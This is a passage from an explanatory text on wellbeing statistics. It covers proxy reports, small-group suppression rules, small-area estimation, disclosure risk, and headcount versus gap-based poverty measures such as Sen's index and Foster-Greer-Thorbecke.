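Researchers can ask a proxy either "How do you think she would answer?" or "How good do you think her life is?" In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) combined 96 studies of people with dementia to compare the two questions. When proxies tried to answer as the person would, they rated quality of life 0.25 standard deviations lower than the person did. When they gave their own view, the gap was 0.53. If gaps of this size carried over to UK life satisfaction, which has a standard deviation of about 1.7, they would be roughly 0.4 and 0.9 points.

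The true effect of the wording could be smaller. Only two of the 96 studies put both questions to proxies, so most of the comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways. On DEMQOL, contrary to the usual pattern, proxies gave higher ratings than people with dementia gave themselves. Engel and colleagues classify DEMQOL among the questionnaires that ask for the person's likely answer, so it probably accounts for some of that group's smaller gap. However, on the three measures with data from both perspectives, the gap was also smaller when proxies tried to answer as the person would.

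There is less evidence about people with intellectual disabilities. *Using Proxies to assess Quality of Life* (Rand and Caiels, 2015) reviewed 79 articles on adults with various conditions. One of these covered an American survey of 923 people with intellectual disabilities. Proxies supplied 18% of the responses, and their answers differed from self-reports in seven of eight areas of life, even after adjustment for characteristics such as cognitive ability. A much smaller British study, with ten person-proxy pairs, found no significant difference.

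### When a proxy report is better than none

Rand and Caiels conclude that proxy reports and self-reports aren't interchangeable, but that doesn't mean a survey should discard proxy reports. Leaving people out causes an error too. By the coverage bias formula, the error is $e\,(M_{in} - M_{out})$, where $e$ is now the share of people who can't answer, $M_{out}$ the average score they would give if they could, and $M_{in}$ the average of their stand-ins. If proxies answer instead and are wrong by $d$ points on average, the mean is wrong by $e\,d$. Proxy reports therefore give the more accurate mean when

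$$|d| < |M_{in} - M_{out}|.$$

Suppose that five of the ten low scorers in the example population can't answer, and the survey averages only the other 95 people. The mean is then 7.74 instead of 7.5. If proxies rate the five at 2 instead of 3, the mean is 7.45, which is much closer to 7.5. Proxies would have to be wrong by more than 4.7 points to do worse than leaving the five out.

Now suppose that the five people who can't answer are among the 90 whose true score is 8, and that proxies, who find it hard to imagine such a life being good, rate them at 5. The mean falls to 7.35. Leaving the five out would have given 7.47, which is close to the true mean. So whether to accept proxy reports depends largely on whether the disability paradox extends to people too disabled to answer, which nobody can measure directly.

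The headcount is more sensitive than the mean to overly optimistic proxies. If carers rate the five low scorers at 5 instead of 3, the mean is 7.6, clearly closer to the true mean than the 7.74 we get by leaving them out. But all five are now at the threshold instead of below it, so the headcount is 5%, when the true figure is 10% and omitting them would have given 5.3%.

Rand and Caiels list several ways to handle proxy reports. Analysts can adjust them statistically, exclude them or analyse them separately, and surveys can collect both a self-report and a proxy report for everyone who can answer for themselves. For a national figure, I would publish the mean and headcount with and without proxy reports, so that readers could see how much the figures depend on them.

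### Observing behaviour

Another approach is to ask other people about things they can see. The QUALID questionnaire asks staff or relatives how often in the past week a resident showed each of 11 behaviours that suggest a good or bad quality of life. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, staff and relatives agreed better on QUALID (a correlation of 0.50) than on DEMQOL (0.37).

But staff QUALID ratings correlated at only 0.11 with residents' own ratings on both the EQ-5D-5L and the QOL-AD. Observers can evidently agree with each other about someone's behaviour without capturing what that person would say. Observation is still useful for people who can't say anything, especially for detecting distress. Converting the results into life satisfaction scores for the national average would be a mistake, because visible distress over a week is different from a judgement about one's life.

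### England's adult social care survey

England already has a large survey of people who often need help to answer. Each year, councils post a questionnaire to a sample of adults who receive long-term care that the council pays for or manages. The survey covers care homes as well as private homes. Its general question about quality of life uses worded answers, from "so good, it could not be better" to "so bad, it could not be worse", so the results can't simply be combined with the ONS figures.

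The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which is responsible for the survey, tries hard to help people answer for themselves. For the 2025 to 2026 survey, DHSC's *Guidance for the adult social care survey, England* tells councils to send people with learning disabilities a plain English version, with pictures and one question per page. Councils must also supply Braille, audio or other formats on request, and can interview people who ask for it and can't get suitable help with the postal form.

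Small changes in wording can change how people understand a question. According to DHSC's *Personal social services ASCS report, England* (2025), which covers the 2024 to 2025 survey, people who tested an early draft took "I can get" food and drink to mean getting it without help. Changing this to "I get" solved the problem. The development work also led to a recommendation of at most five answer options for people with learning disabilities. The ONS life satisfaction question has eleven, so an adapted version would need a simpler scale, and statisticians would have to work out how its answers compare with those to the original.

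Under the guidance, helpers must not be involved in delivering the person's care, because people may not want to criticise a service in front of someone who provides it, but this rule is hard to enforce. In the 2024 to 2025 survey, DHSC found that 25.0% of respondents had help from a care worker, rising to 42.9% among people receiving learning disability support. Only 24.2% of all respondents had no help. In 8.2% of cases, someone had filled in the questionnaire without involving the person, against the instructions.

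That share was already about 8% between 2011 and 2013, and it was one reason for developing a proxy version of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), the set of questions on which much of the survey is based. In the proxy version, helpers give both their own opinion and the answer they think the person would give. If the two differ widely, an analyst knows the rating depends on whose view it represents. But DHSC doesn't list the proxy version among the materials for the 2025 to 2026 survey, so helpers who answer for someone else still use a form designed for self-reports.

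DHSC's rules are stricter for people who lack the mental capacity to consent to take part. If a council has no information about a care home resident's capacity, it writes to the home's manager to ask. If the manager doesn't reply, the council assumes the resident can consent. Councils exclude anyone they know to lack capacity, including anyone under a deprivation of liberty safeguard. This is a legal authorisation to restrict the freedom of someone who can't make decisions about their own care. Councils also exclude people with a permanent loss of capacity from future surveys.

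If the council has already selected such a person, it replaces them with someone in the same age group who receives support for the same main reason in the same kind of setting. It might therefore replace a nursing home resident who has advanced dementia with one who has milder dementia.

People councils remove from the sample still count towards the population the results describe. DHSC weights the answers to represent all 643,050 eligible people and estimates that 10.3% of them, or about 66,000, had a bad quality of life or worse in 2024 to 2025. Suppose a tenth of the 643,050 lacked capacity and 30% of those had a bad quality of life or worse. The true share would then be 12.3%, and the published estimate would be about 12,700 people too low.

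DHSC says the capacity checks are needed to comply with the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and the survey's ethical approval. But a person who can't weigh up whether to join a survey may still be able to say how they feel. In Robertson and colleagues' study, 20% of residents had the capacity to consent, while in Griffiths and colleagues' study, 52% answered at least some questions about their own quality of life. The two studies recruited residents differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that excluding people who lack the capacity to consent leaves out many who could have answered.

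Robertson and colleagues worked under the same Act and included the other 80% by consulting a relative or, if there was none, a professional who knew the resident well. Doing this for everyone in a postal survey of 248,000 people would be expensive, but a random subsample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate how much the people councils now exclude differ from those who replace them.

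## Groups too small to appear in the tables

Someone can be in the sampling frame and answer every survey question, and still be missing from the published tables because too few people like them took part. Disaggregation, or splitting a national figure by groups such as age or ethnicity, is the main way to find out who is doing badly. But every split leaves fewer respondents in each group, and at some point a statistical office stops publishing the results.

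### What disaggregation has revealed

New Zealand's average life satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 in 2023, according to the NZ Herald's report of figures from Stats NZ, the country's statistics office. It was 6.9 for LGBT+ people and 6.3 for disabled people. If disabled people were a tenth of adults, their lower scores would reduce the national average by only 0.14 points, so readers couldn't detect the gap from that average alone.

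The difference is easier to see at the lower end of the scale. Figure.NZ's *Overall life satisfaction among people aged 15 and over in New Zealand*, which reproduces the Stats NZ data, shows that 43% of disabled people rated their lives at 6 or below, compared with 17.3% of other people.

These figures depend on who counts as disabled. With a shorter set of questions about disability, the shares in the same survey were 38.6% and 19.3%, according to Figure.NZ. The longer set also asks about anxiety and depression, so one would expect the people it identifies to be less satisfied (see the notes to Figure.NZ's *Overall life satisfaction among people in New Zealand*). Results were more favourable in a separate 2023 disability survey, where 68% of disabled adults scored 7 or more, according to *Many disabled people doing well* by Whaikaha, New Zealand's Ministry of Disabled People. That leaves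 about 32% at 6 or below. This survey used yet another definition of disability and conducted 74% of its interviews by telephone, which tends to raise reported wellbeing.

Emerson, Fortune and colleagues found a similar gap in three national surveys, which they analysed in *The Wellbeing of Working-Age Adults with and without Disability in the UK*. Disabled people had lower wellbeing on all four ONS questions in each survey. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity, partnership, education and employment accounted for about a third of the effect of disability on life satisfaction. The gap was much larger among people who were unemployed or outside the labour force than among people in work, so even a separate figure for disabled people hides large differences between them.

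### The UK suppression rules

ONS doesn't publish a wellbeing estimate if any of these is true:

- fewer than 50 people answered,
- the numerator is five or fewer (for example, only five respondents had low satisfaction),
- the coefficient of variation is above 20%.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard error of an estimate divided by the estimate. The standard error is the typical size of the error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. ONS calls an estimate precise if its CV is at most 5%, reasonably precise up to 10% and acceptable up to 20%.

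The rules for leaving small groups out of the tables have two purposes, reliability and privacy. An average of six answers could easily be a point too high or too low. If a table showed that one of the 60 respondents from a small community had very low satisfaction, a neighbour who knew some of them might guess who it was.

The CV rule treats averages and headcounts very differently. With $n$ respondents from a simple random sample, a group with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$ has

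$$\text{CV of the mean} = \frac{s}{M\sqrt{n}}.$$

If a group has the UK's mean of 7.5 and standard deviation of about 1.7, a sample of 50 respondents gives a coefficient of variation of 3.2%. ONS would publish this average and label it precise.

If a share $p$ of the group scores below 5, the CV of the headcount is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}.$$

With 50 respondents and a headcount of 5%, the relative standard error is 62%, more than three times the 20% limit. Meeting the limit requires $25(1-p)/p$ respondents, where $p$ is the headcount, which is 475 for a headcount of 5%.

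| Share of the group below 5 | Respondents needed | Low scorers expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,225 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 475 | 23.75 |
| 10% | 225 | 22.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |

The last column shows that the CV rule in effect requires 20 to 25 low scorers, which makes it far stricter than the rule about numerators of five or fewer. It is also stricter for groups in which low scores are rare. If a fifth of a small group scores low, the number of low scorers can be published with 100 respondents, but if only a twentieth does, nearly five times as many respondents are needed.

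Suppose 90% of a small ethnic group's members score 8 and 10% score 3, as in the example population. With 50 respondents, ONS could publish the group's average of about 7.5, which is the same as the UK's. It would need about 225 respondents to publish the share of members with low scores, which is twice the UK's.

In a dataset with 90,000 valid answers, or about one for every 600 adults, a group needs about 30,000 adults for its average to be published and about 290,000 for a 5% headcount. For a quarterly figure based on 20,000 people, the thresholds rise to roughly 140,000 and 1.3 million. Weighting raises the real thresholds somewhat.

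The CV is also an odd measure of reliability for small shares. Among the same 50 respondents, the share who do *not* have low satisfaction is 95%, with a CV of only 3.2%. This share passes the test easily while the 5% share with low satisfaction fails it badly, even though both have the same margin of error, about 6 percentage points either way.

New Zealand's disability survey has looser rules. Stats NZ's *Household Disability Survey 2023* (2025) suppresses a percentage if its numerator or denominator represents fewer than 1,000 people or comes from fewer than six respondents. If the margin of error is large compared with the estimate, Stats NZ still publishes the figure but marks it with one or two asterisks. Under these rules, a group in which 5% of people score low would need only about 120 respondents for that figure to be published, provided that the six low scorers represent at least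 1,000 people.

Publishing an unreliable figure with an asterisk is better than leaving the cell blank, because a reader who sees "5%, give or take 4" learns that the true figure is probably not 20%. However, a journalist may quote the 5% without the margin, and an office that publishes hundreds of noisy figures will publish some alarming ones by chance.

### Crossed categories

Small groups get much smaller when analysts combine characteristics. Splitting 90,000 respondents by sex, ten age bands and the UK's 12 regions and nations produces 240 cells, averaging 375 people each. Adding disability doubles the number of cells and reduces the average to 188. Adding five ethnic categories reduces it to 38, which is too few to report even average wellbeing. Most cells would be smaller than that, because the largest categories contain most of the people.

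People of Chinese ethnicity made up 0.8% of adults in England and Wales in the 2011 census. At the same share, the 90,000 respondents would include 720 of them, enough for a 5% headcount. About 360 would be women, too few for that headcount. If a third of these women were in a particular age band, that would leave 120, and if 22% of those were disabled, about 27. ONS could not publish any wellbeing figure for those 27 women.

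The New Zealand disability survey had 21,636 respondents and oversampled disabled people, but it still included too few Asian LGBTIQ+ adults for Stats NZ to publish their disability rate. Stats NZ did publish the rate for Māori LGBTIQ+ adults, which was 45%, compared with 22% for other Māori adults.

Merging categories avoids empty cells but can hide the people an analyst is looking for. Emerson and colleagues reduced ethnicity to white British and everyone else because the three surveys classified it differently. They found that the wellbeing gap between disabled and non-disabled people was mostly larger among white British people, but readers can infer little from this about any particular minority.

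### Groups without a category

A group can also be missing from the tables because the questionnaire has no category for it. Its members' scores count towards the national average, but nobody can calculate a separate average for the group. This makes it a hidden group, one whose members are absent from the data or not labelled in it. More interviews don't help unless interviewers record who belongs to the group.

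New Zealand's General Social Survey first collected wellbeing data by sexual identity in 2018, according to Stats NZ's *New sexual identity wellbeing data reflects diversity of New Zealanders* (2019). About six in ten bisexual people rated their life satisfaction at 7 or more, a smaller share than among straight, gay or lesbian people, as Newshub's *Bisexuals less satisfied with life than gay and straight people* (2019) reported. A single category for everyone who isn't straight would have hidden the difference between bisexual people and gay or lesbian people. The 2021 survey included too few transgender people for reliable estimates, so the first figures for them came from the 2023 survey.

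Statistical offices can't give every group a category. In a consultation on the standard ethnicity question for UK government surveys, people asked for more than 180 additional groups, according to ONS's *Government Statistical Service Harmonisation* (2025). ONS's reasons for not adding them all include limited space on paper forms, the burden on respondents and the loss of comparability with earlier data. By October 2026 it had chosen seven options for further research: Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali, Ukrainian, and separate boxes for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. None is certain to appear in the new standard, which ONS plans to publish in spring 2027.

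To reach this stage, a group needed strong evidence that public bodies need data about it, for example to monitor equality. This is a sensible test, but it favours groups that already have some data or an organisation to speak for them. A group that is doing badly without anyone noticing will find it hard to show why it needs a category. People can still write in an answer, and ONS is reviewing those answers separately, which should help identify some groups that nobody campaigned for.

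### Boosted samples, pooled years and linked records

The most direct remedy is a boosted sample, which includes extra people from a small group, as in the first section's district example. Magda Borkowska's review of Understanding Society, a large UK panel survey, shows how well this can work. The survey added ethnic minority respondents at the start, in 2009–10, and again in its sixth round. By the eighth round, in 2016–17, it had about 33,500 adult respondents in England and Wales, including 1,471 Bangladeshi people. A sample without boosts would have included about 200, because Bangladeshi people were 0.6% of adults there in the 2011 census.

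The survey did much worse at representing Chinese people. It had 315 Chinese respondents in the first round and 150 in the eighth, when a proportional sample would have had about 270. Under the ONS rules, 150 respondents are enough to report an average but not a share of 5%.

A boost also requires a way to find the group. Understanding Society took its extra minority respondents from areas where many people from minorities live. Members of the same minorities who live elsewhere are rarer in the sample and carry larger weights, so the estimates are less precise than one would expect from the number of respondents. New Zealand's disability survey had a better source, because it used answers to the 2023 census to select people likely to be disabled. But this excluded anyone who had not completed the census.

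Pooling several years of data is cheaper. As of 2018, ONS also produced wellbeing datasets covering three years. If a group has 160 new respondents each year, three years give 480, just enough for a 5% headcount. But pooling hides sudden changes. If the group's headcount is 5% for two years and then jumps to 14%, the pooled figure is only 8%. It won't reach 14% until the group's headcount has been that high for three years.

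Panel surveys can combine several rounds to build larger samples of people who belong to a group only briefly. Understanding Society never had more than 67 foster children in any one round, but it observed 219 different foster children over eight rounds. It also recorded 312 people who had moved because they were evicted from rented homes. Such samples help researchers study what happens to people after foster care or eviction, but they don't describe any particular year. They also grow slowly if families hide what happened. Borkowska estimates that 88 to 113 panel members would be expected to go to prison in each round, but the survey recorded 32 cases in five rounds, probably in part because relatives don't like to mention it.

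Linking survey answers to other records adds information about each respondent, but it doesn't add respondents. Stats NZ linked people's disability survey answers to their census records, using ID numbers instead of names. It could then compare disabled people by housing, income or LGBTIQ+ status without asking about these again. ONS is considering using linked administrative records to replace some questions in the 2031 census in England and Wales.

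Linking data sources is the best remedy for a missing category if another source records it, but often none does. *Disability data gaps leave health inequities hidden, new report finds* (Health Quality and Safety Commission, 2026) describes a New Zealand health agency's June 2026 report, which found that disability is largely invisible in national health data. Linking also can't make a small sample larger. If only 27 respondents are young disabled Chinese women, knowing more about each of them doesn't make their average more reliable.

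Of these remedies, only boosts provide more information about a small group in the current year. They are also the most expensive, and ONS has been cutting the extra samples in its main household survey.

### Small-area estimation

Statisticians can also combine the few answers they have from a group with a prediction based on other groups. This method is called small-area estimation because it was first used for small places, but it works for any kind of group. The standard version comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small American towns.

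First, the statistician fits a model that predicts each group's average life satisfaction from facts such as its unemployment rate and age structure. The published estimate is then a weighted average of the group's own survey result $y$ and the prediction $m$:

$$\hat\theta = \gamma\, y + (1-\gamma)\, m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \psi}.$$

The between-group variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far groups' true averages tend to be from their predictions. The sampling variance $\psi$ is the square of the standard error of the group's own result. A smaller sample makes $\psi$ larger, so the estimate relies more on the prediction.

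Suppose the between-group variance is 0.09 and the sampling variance is 0.16, which is about what 18 respondents would give. The weight on the group's own result is then 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. If the group averages 5.0 in the survey and the model predicts 7.5, the estimate is

$$0.36 \times 5.0 + 0.64 \times 7.5 = 6.6.$$

A group whose survey average is 5.0, the bottom of the medium band, now looks only slightly less satisfied than the rest of the country because its estimate is pulled towards the prediction. The table shows how many respondents it would take to overcome this pull if the group's survey average stayed the same.

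| Respondents | Weight on the group's own result | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 5.6 |
| 475 | 0.94 | 5.2 |

The method is popular because it is more accurate for most groups. If the model is right, the typical error in this example falls from 0.40 points to 0.24. Extreme results in small samples are often flukes, and pulling them towards the prediction usually brings them closer to the truth. But the method gives worse estimates for groups that really are unusual, including very unhappy ones.

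The numbers in the example should make a statistician doubt the model. If the model were right, the gap between a group's survey result and its prediction would have a standard deviation of 0.5, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16. A gap of 2.5 points is five standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million groups. The model has much more likely left out something that makes this group's lives worse, such as a hostile neighbourhood or a closed factory. Yet the formula gives the group's own result a weight of 0.36 however large the gap is.

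Fay and Herriot partly solved this problem by keeping each estimate within one standard error of the survey result. In the example, the standard error is 0.4, so the published figure would be 5.4 instead of 6.6. An office can also publish the survey result next to the modelled one, or send interviewers back to any group where the two are very far apart. Sending interviewers back is the most useful option because it can show whether the low score was a fluke.

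### The risk of exposing a group

A serious objection to all these efforts is that counting a group can expose its members. Someone who has told an interviewer about their sexuality may not have told their family, and the smaller the cell in a table, the easier it is to recognise the people in it.

Readers can sometimes work out the value of a blank cell from the rest of the table. In its disability survey, Stats NZ published no estimates for people whose gender is neither male nor female, because the sample included very few of them. But the published tables show 851,000 disabled people, including 377,000 males and 466,000 females, which leaves about 8,000 with another gender or none recorded. Stats NZ rounds these figures to the nearest thousand, so the result could be off by up to 1,500, and it identifies nobody. The same subtraction in an unrounded table for a small town might identify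 someone. Statistics offices therefore sometimes blank out a second cell to protect the first, or change the numbers slightly. Stats NZ uses random rounding for census counts, according to its *LGBTIQ+ people in Aotearoa New Zealand*.

These techniques protect individuals, but a hostile government may only need to know where a group lives. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, without names, which helped it plan their removal to internment camps. Suppressing small cells would not have prevented this, because the counts that put people in danger were the largest ones.

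People who fear such uses may refuse to answer or hide their identity, which also makes the figures less accurate. Letting people skip the question partly addresses this. Australia's census first asked about sexual orientation and gender identity in August 2026, and the questions were optional, according to ABC News' *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (2026).

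The objection is strongest against local tables and records that link names to sensitive characteristics, and weaker against a national average for a group of 30,000 people, based on a sample survey that kept no names with the answers. Researchers can also study small groups without a detailed published table, because ONS deposits its survey data in an archive where approved researchers can analyse them under licence. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on what a government would do with the information, and the people in the group are often better judges of that than the statistical office.

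## Counting people below a threshold

Statistical offices publish a headcount next to the mean because two populations with the same mean can have very different numbers of people at the bottom. The example population, with 90 people at 8 and 10 at 3, has a mean of 7.5. A population with 50 people at 7 and 50 at 8 has the same mean, but nobody in it is below 5.

A headcount can't replace the mean, because it misses changes among people who stay at or above the threshold. If the 90 people at 8 all fell to 5, the mean would drop from 7.5 to 4.8, but the share below 5 would still be 10%.

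### The UK's low band

ONS counts life satisfaction scores from 0 to 4 as low. When it tested its questions, people treated 5 as the midpoint and mostly saw anything lower as a negative answer, according to ONS's FAQ. People who scored 4 or below were also much more likely than those who scored 5 to have characteristics and circumstances associated with poor wellbeing. ONS wanted a group narrow enough to tell policymakers something about the people who are doing worst.

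ONS has not always used this cutoff. In its first experimental results for small areas, it used only two groups, 0 to 6 and 7 to 10, so that each would contain enough people. It later went back to four bands and suppressed the unreliable local figures instead.

A different cutoff gives a very different count. The World Wellbeing Movement (2026), a non-profit that promotes wellbeing as a policy goal, estimates that around 1 in 8 UK adults live below its "Happiness Poverty Line". ONS's latest quarterly figure for low satisfaction is 5.0%. Both figures use ONS data, so the Happiness Poverty Line must be higher than the ONS cutoff. Ignoring the difference in dates, about 4 million adults fall between the two cutoffs.

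If the cutoff stays the same, changes over time are more informative than the level. In its September 2026 bulletin, ONS compares the 5.0% in January to March 2026 with 6.4% in April to June 2021. The difference equals about 770,000 adults and is too large to be sampling error. However, the 2021 figure dates from the pandemic, and the 2026 share is about the same as in early 2019.

The share of people below a threshold can fall while their number rises. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, use this example to show that economists and aid workers can disagree about whether poverty has gone up.

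The ONS classes a fall in the share of people with low satisfaction as a "positive change". That is usually reasonable, but the share can fall even when satisfaction among the people at the very bottom doesn't improve or gets worse.

### Helping the people closest to the line

Suppose four people have life satisfaction scores of 1, 2, 4 and 4, and the threshold is 5. A government has enough money to raise their scores by two points in total. If it raises both people at 4 to 5, the number below the threshold falls from four to two. If it instead raises the person at 1 to 3, the number stays at four.

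The government can also cut the headcount by making the worst-off person worse off. If a policy takes a point from the person at 1 and gives it to one of the people at 4, the scores become 0, 2, 4 and 5. The number below the threshold falls from four to three.

Poverty headcounts have the same problem. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes six people, four of whom have incomes below a poverty line of $1,100. A policymaker with $1,000 to spend can lift the richest of the four to the line for $100 and the next for $300. The remaining $600 isn't enough to lift either of the other two, so a policymaker who cares only about the headcount has no reason to spend it.

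The handbook also considers a rise in the price of rice in a country where most rice consumers are poorer than the producers. The producers gain and the consumers lose. Consumers who were already poor become poorer, but this doesn't change the headcount, so the number of poor people would most likely fall.

### Sen's axioms

The economist Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a new measure to avoid such shortcomings. He separated the question of who is poor from the question of how to combine information about the poor into one figure. Most earlier work had dealt only with who is poor. Sen stated two basic requirements for the combined figure:

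- **Monotonicity:** if a person below the line loses income and nothing else changes, measured poverty must rise.
- **Transfer:** if a person below the line gives income to someone richer and nothing else changes, measured poverty must rise.

The headcount violates both axioms. Another common measure, the poverty gap, adds up how far each poor person is below the line. It satisfies monotonicity, but as Sen points out, it violates the transfer axiom, because moving a dollar from a very poor person to a slightly less poor one leaves the total gap unchanged.

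Sen's solution was to give each person's gap a weight based on rank. Among four poor people, the poorest person's gap counts four times, the next three times, and so on. For large groups, the resulting index is

$$S = H\,[\,I + (1-I)\,G\,],$$

where $H$ is the headcount, $I$ is the average gap of the people below the line as a share of the threshold, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient among them. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same amount.

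### The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures

James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke developed a simpler alternative, which they published in 1984. Thorbecke and Greer were looking for a way to measure food poverty in Kenya, and they doubted that a person's weight should depend on their rank among the poor. They used the size of the person's own gap instead. For a population of $n$ people with scores $x_i$ and a threshold $z$, the formula is

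$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i<z}\left(\frac{z-x_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much more a large gap counts than a small one. A person whose gap is twice as large adds $2^\alpha$ times as much to the total. With $\alpha = 0$, everyone below the threshold counts as 1, so $P_0$ is the headcount. $P_1$ averages the gaps, and $P_2$ averages their squares. As $\alpha$ increases further, the result depends more and more on the person with the lowest score.

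The four people at 1, 2, 4 and 4 have gaps of 4, 3, 1 and 1 points. The squares of these gaps sum to 16 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 27. Helping the two people at 4 reduces this sum to 25, and helping the person at 1 reduces it to 15. Dividing each sum by 4 × 5² = 100 gives $P_2$. The table also shows the other measures.

| Outcome | Scores | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.588 |
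| Both people at 4 gain a point | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| The person at 1 gains two points | 3, 2, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.438 |
| The person at 1 loses a point to one at 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.583 |

The squared gap is the only one of the four measures that falls most when the help goes to the person at 1. It is also the only one that rises when that person loses a point to someone better off.

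The Sen index falls slightly in the last row because the person who receives the point crosses the threshold, which reduces the headcount. Sen wrote that his index satisfies both axioms, but this case violates the transfer axiom as he stated it. Foster and colleagues state a weaker version of the axiom, in which both people are poor. Sen's exact formula for small groups gives somewhat different values but ranks the four outcomes in the same order.

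The squared gap also reflects the harm from policy X, which lowers the scores of the ten worst-off people in the example population from 3 to 2. The headcount stays at 10%, but $P_2$ rises from 0.016 to 0.036.

Another advantage of the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures is that the national figure, like the national mean, is a weighted average of the groups' figures. So if poverty rises in one group, stays the same in the others and nobody changes group, the national figure must rise. The Sen index sometimes breaks this rule because a person's weight depends on how they rank against people in other groups.

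$P_2$ is hard to interpret on its own. Most readers understand "5% of adults have low life satisfaction", but a value of 0.016 means little without another year or country to compare it with.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how a government should spend a fixed budget to reduce each poverty measure as much as possible. They assumed the government could give any amount of money to any poor person but couldn't take money from anyone.

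- **Headcount:** give the money to the people closest to the line, and lift as many of them over it as possible.
- **Poverty gap:** any division among the poor is equally good, as long as nobody gets more than they need to reach the line.
- **Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures with $\alpha$ above 1:** raise the poorest person to the level of the next poorest, then raise both together, and continue until the money runs out.
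- **Sen index:** help the poorest, the people closest to the line, or some of each, depending on the incomes of the poor and the size of the budget.

In one example, ten people live below a poverty line of $20. One has $0.10, eight have $10 each and one has $19.90. The government has $10.10 to spend. The Sen index is lowest if the government spends 10 cents to lift the person with $19.90 over the line and the rest to help the poorest.

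Bourguignon and Fields also note that without the rule against taking money from the poor, a government could reduce the headcount further by taking from the poorest to lift others over the line.

For the four people at 1, 2, 4 and 4, two points reduce the sum of squared gaps most when they raise the two lowest scorers to 2.5 each. The sum is then 14.5, compared with 15 if both points go to the person at 1.

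In practice, raising life satisfaction by one point may cost a government much more for some people than for others. Someone at 4 might reach 5 after a short course of therapy, while someone at 1 might need years of support to reach 2. The move from 1 to 2 reduces the sum of squares by 7, and the move from 4 to 5 reduces it by 1. If the first move costs more than seven times as much as the second, the same money reduces even the sum of squares more when it is spent on people at 4.

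### Triage in schools

Some of the best evidence that people respond to a headcount in this way comes from schools. Under the US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools could face penalties if too few pupils reached a set score in reading and maths. This gave teachers a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. Critics call this focus educational triage, after the practice of sorting patients by how much treatment would help them.

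*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied the effect in Chicago's public schools. It compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, when the results began to count under the new law, with fifth graders who took it in 2001, when much less depended on it. It used third-grade scores to compare pupils of similar ability. It also studied a similar reform the district introduced in 1996.

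After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the ability range, but not among the weakest. Evidence of gains among the strongest pupils was mixed.

The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from the differences that its level affected which pupils got teachers' attention. This makes triage a more convincing explanation than a general improvement in teaching, which could also have helped some pupils more than others. However, test scores don't directly measure how teachers spent their time.

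The Chicago results show that a headcount can distort effort when people's jobs or budgets depend on it. They are weaker evidence about national wellbeing statistics. Teachers know which pupils are close to the pass mark, but a ministry that sees only anonymous survey data doesn't know who scores 4. ONS's headcount also carries no penalties like those in the US law. The risk would be greater for a local service that asked its clients for their life satisfaction scores and received funding according to how many rose to 5 or above.

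### Distances on a 0 to 10 scale

Gap measures were designed for income, where the distance from $10 to $20 is the same as from $20 to $30. On a life satisfaction scale, nobody knows whether the steps are equal. A headcount needs only the order of the answers. If everyone understands the scale the same way, it doesn't matter how much worse a 3 is than a 4, because both are below a threshold of 5.

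Ranking the two policies by squared gap can give a different result if the steps are unequal. Suppose the step from 4 to 5 is four times as large as each step below it, perhaps because 5 separates bad lives from acceptable ones. The gaps of the four people are then 7, 6, 4 and 4, and their squares sum to 117. Raising the two people at 4 to 5 reduces the sum to 85, while raising the person at 1 to 3 reduces it only to 93. The ranking changes when the last step is more than about 3.2 times as large as the others.

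A difference that large seems unlikely, but smaller ones could easily change the result in closer cases. Anyone who publishes a squared gap for life satisfaction should therefore check whether the conclusions hold for several plausible spacings of the scale.

### When a plain headcount is defensible

A headcount makes most sense if crossing the line matters in itself. In later work, Bourguignon and Fields argue that this can be true of poverty, citing Adam Smith's example of the linen shirt. A labourer in Smith's day who couldn't afford one would have been ashamed to appear in public, so barely being able to buy one was much better than falling just short. Some philosophers similarly hold that what matters morally is whether people have enough, a view covered in the section on ethical rules.

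People in ONS's tests saw scores below 5 as negative, which is some reason to think that 5 is a special point on the life satisfaction scale. However, many people round their answers to 0, 5 or 10, so some who answer 5 may feel much the same as people who answer 4. The differences ONS found between the two groups also don't show that someone's life changes sharply when their score moves from 4 to 5.

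One compromise is to take a gap measure and add a fixed penalty for each person below the line. Foster and colleagues describe a version by Fields and Bourguignon, $\delta P_0 + P_\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the size of the penalty. With $\alpha = 2$, helping the two people at 4 leaves a score of $0.5\delta + 0.25$, and helping the person at 1 leaves $\delta + 0.15$. Helping the two people at 4 is therefore better only if $\delta$ is more than 0.2, which is a fifth of the squared gap of a person at 0.

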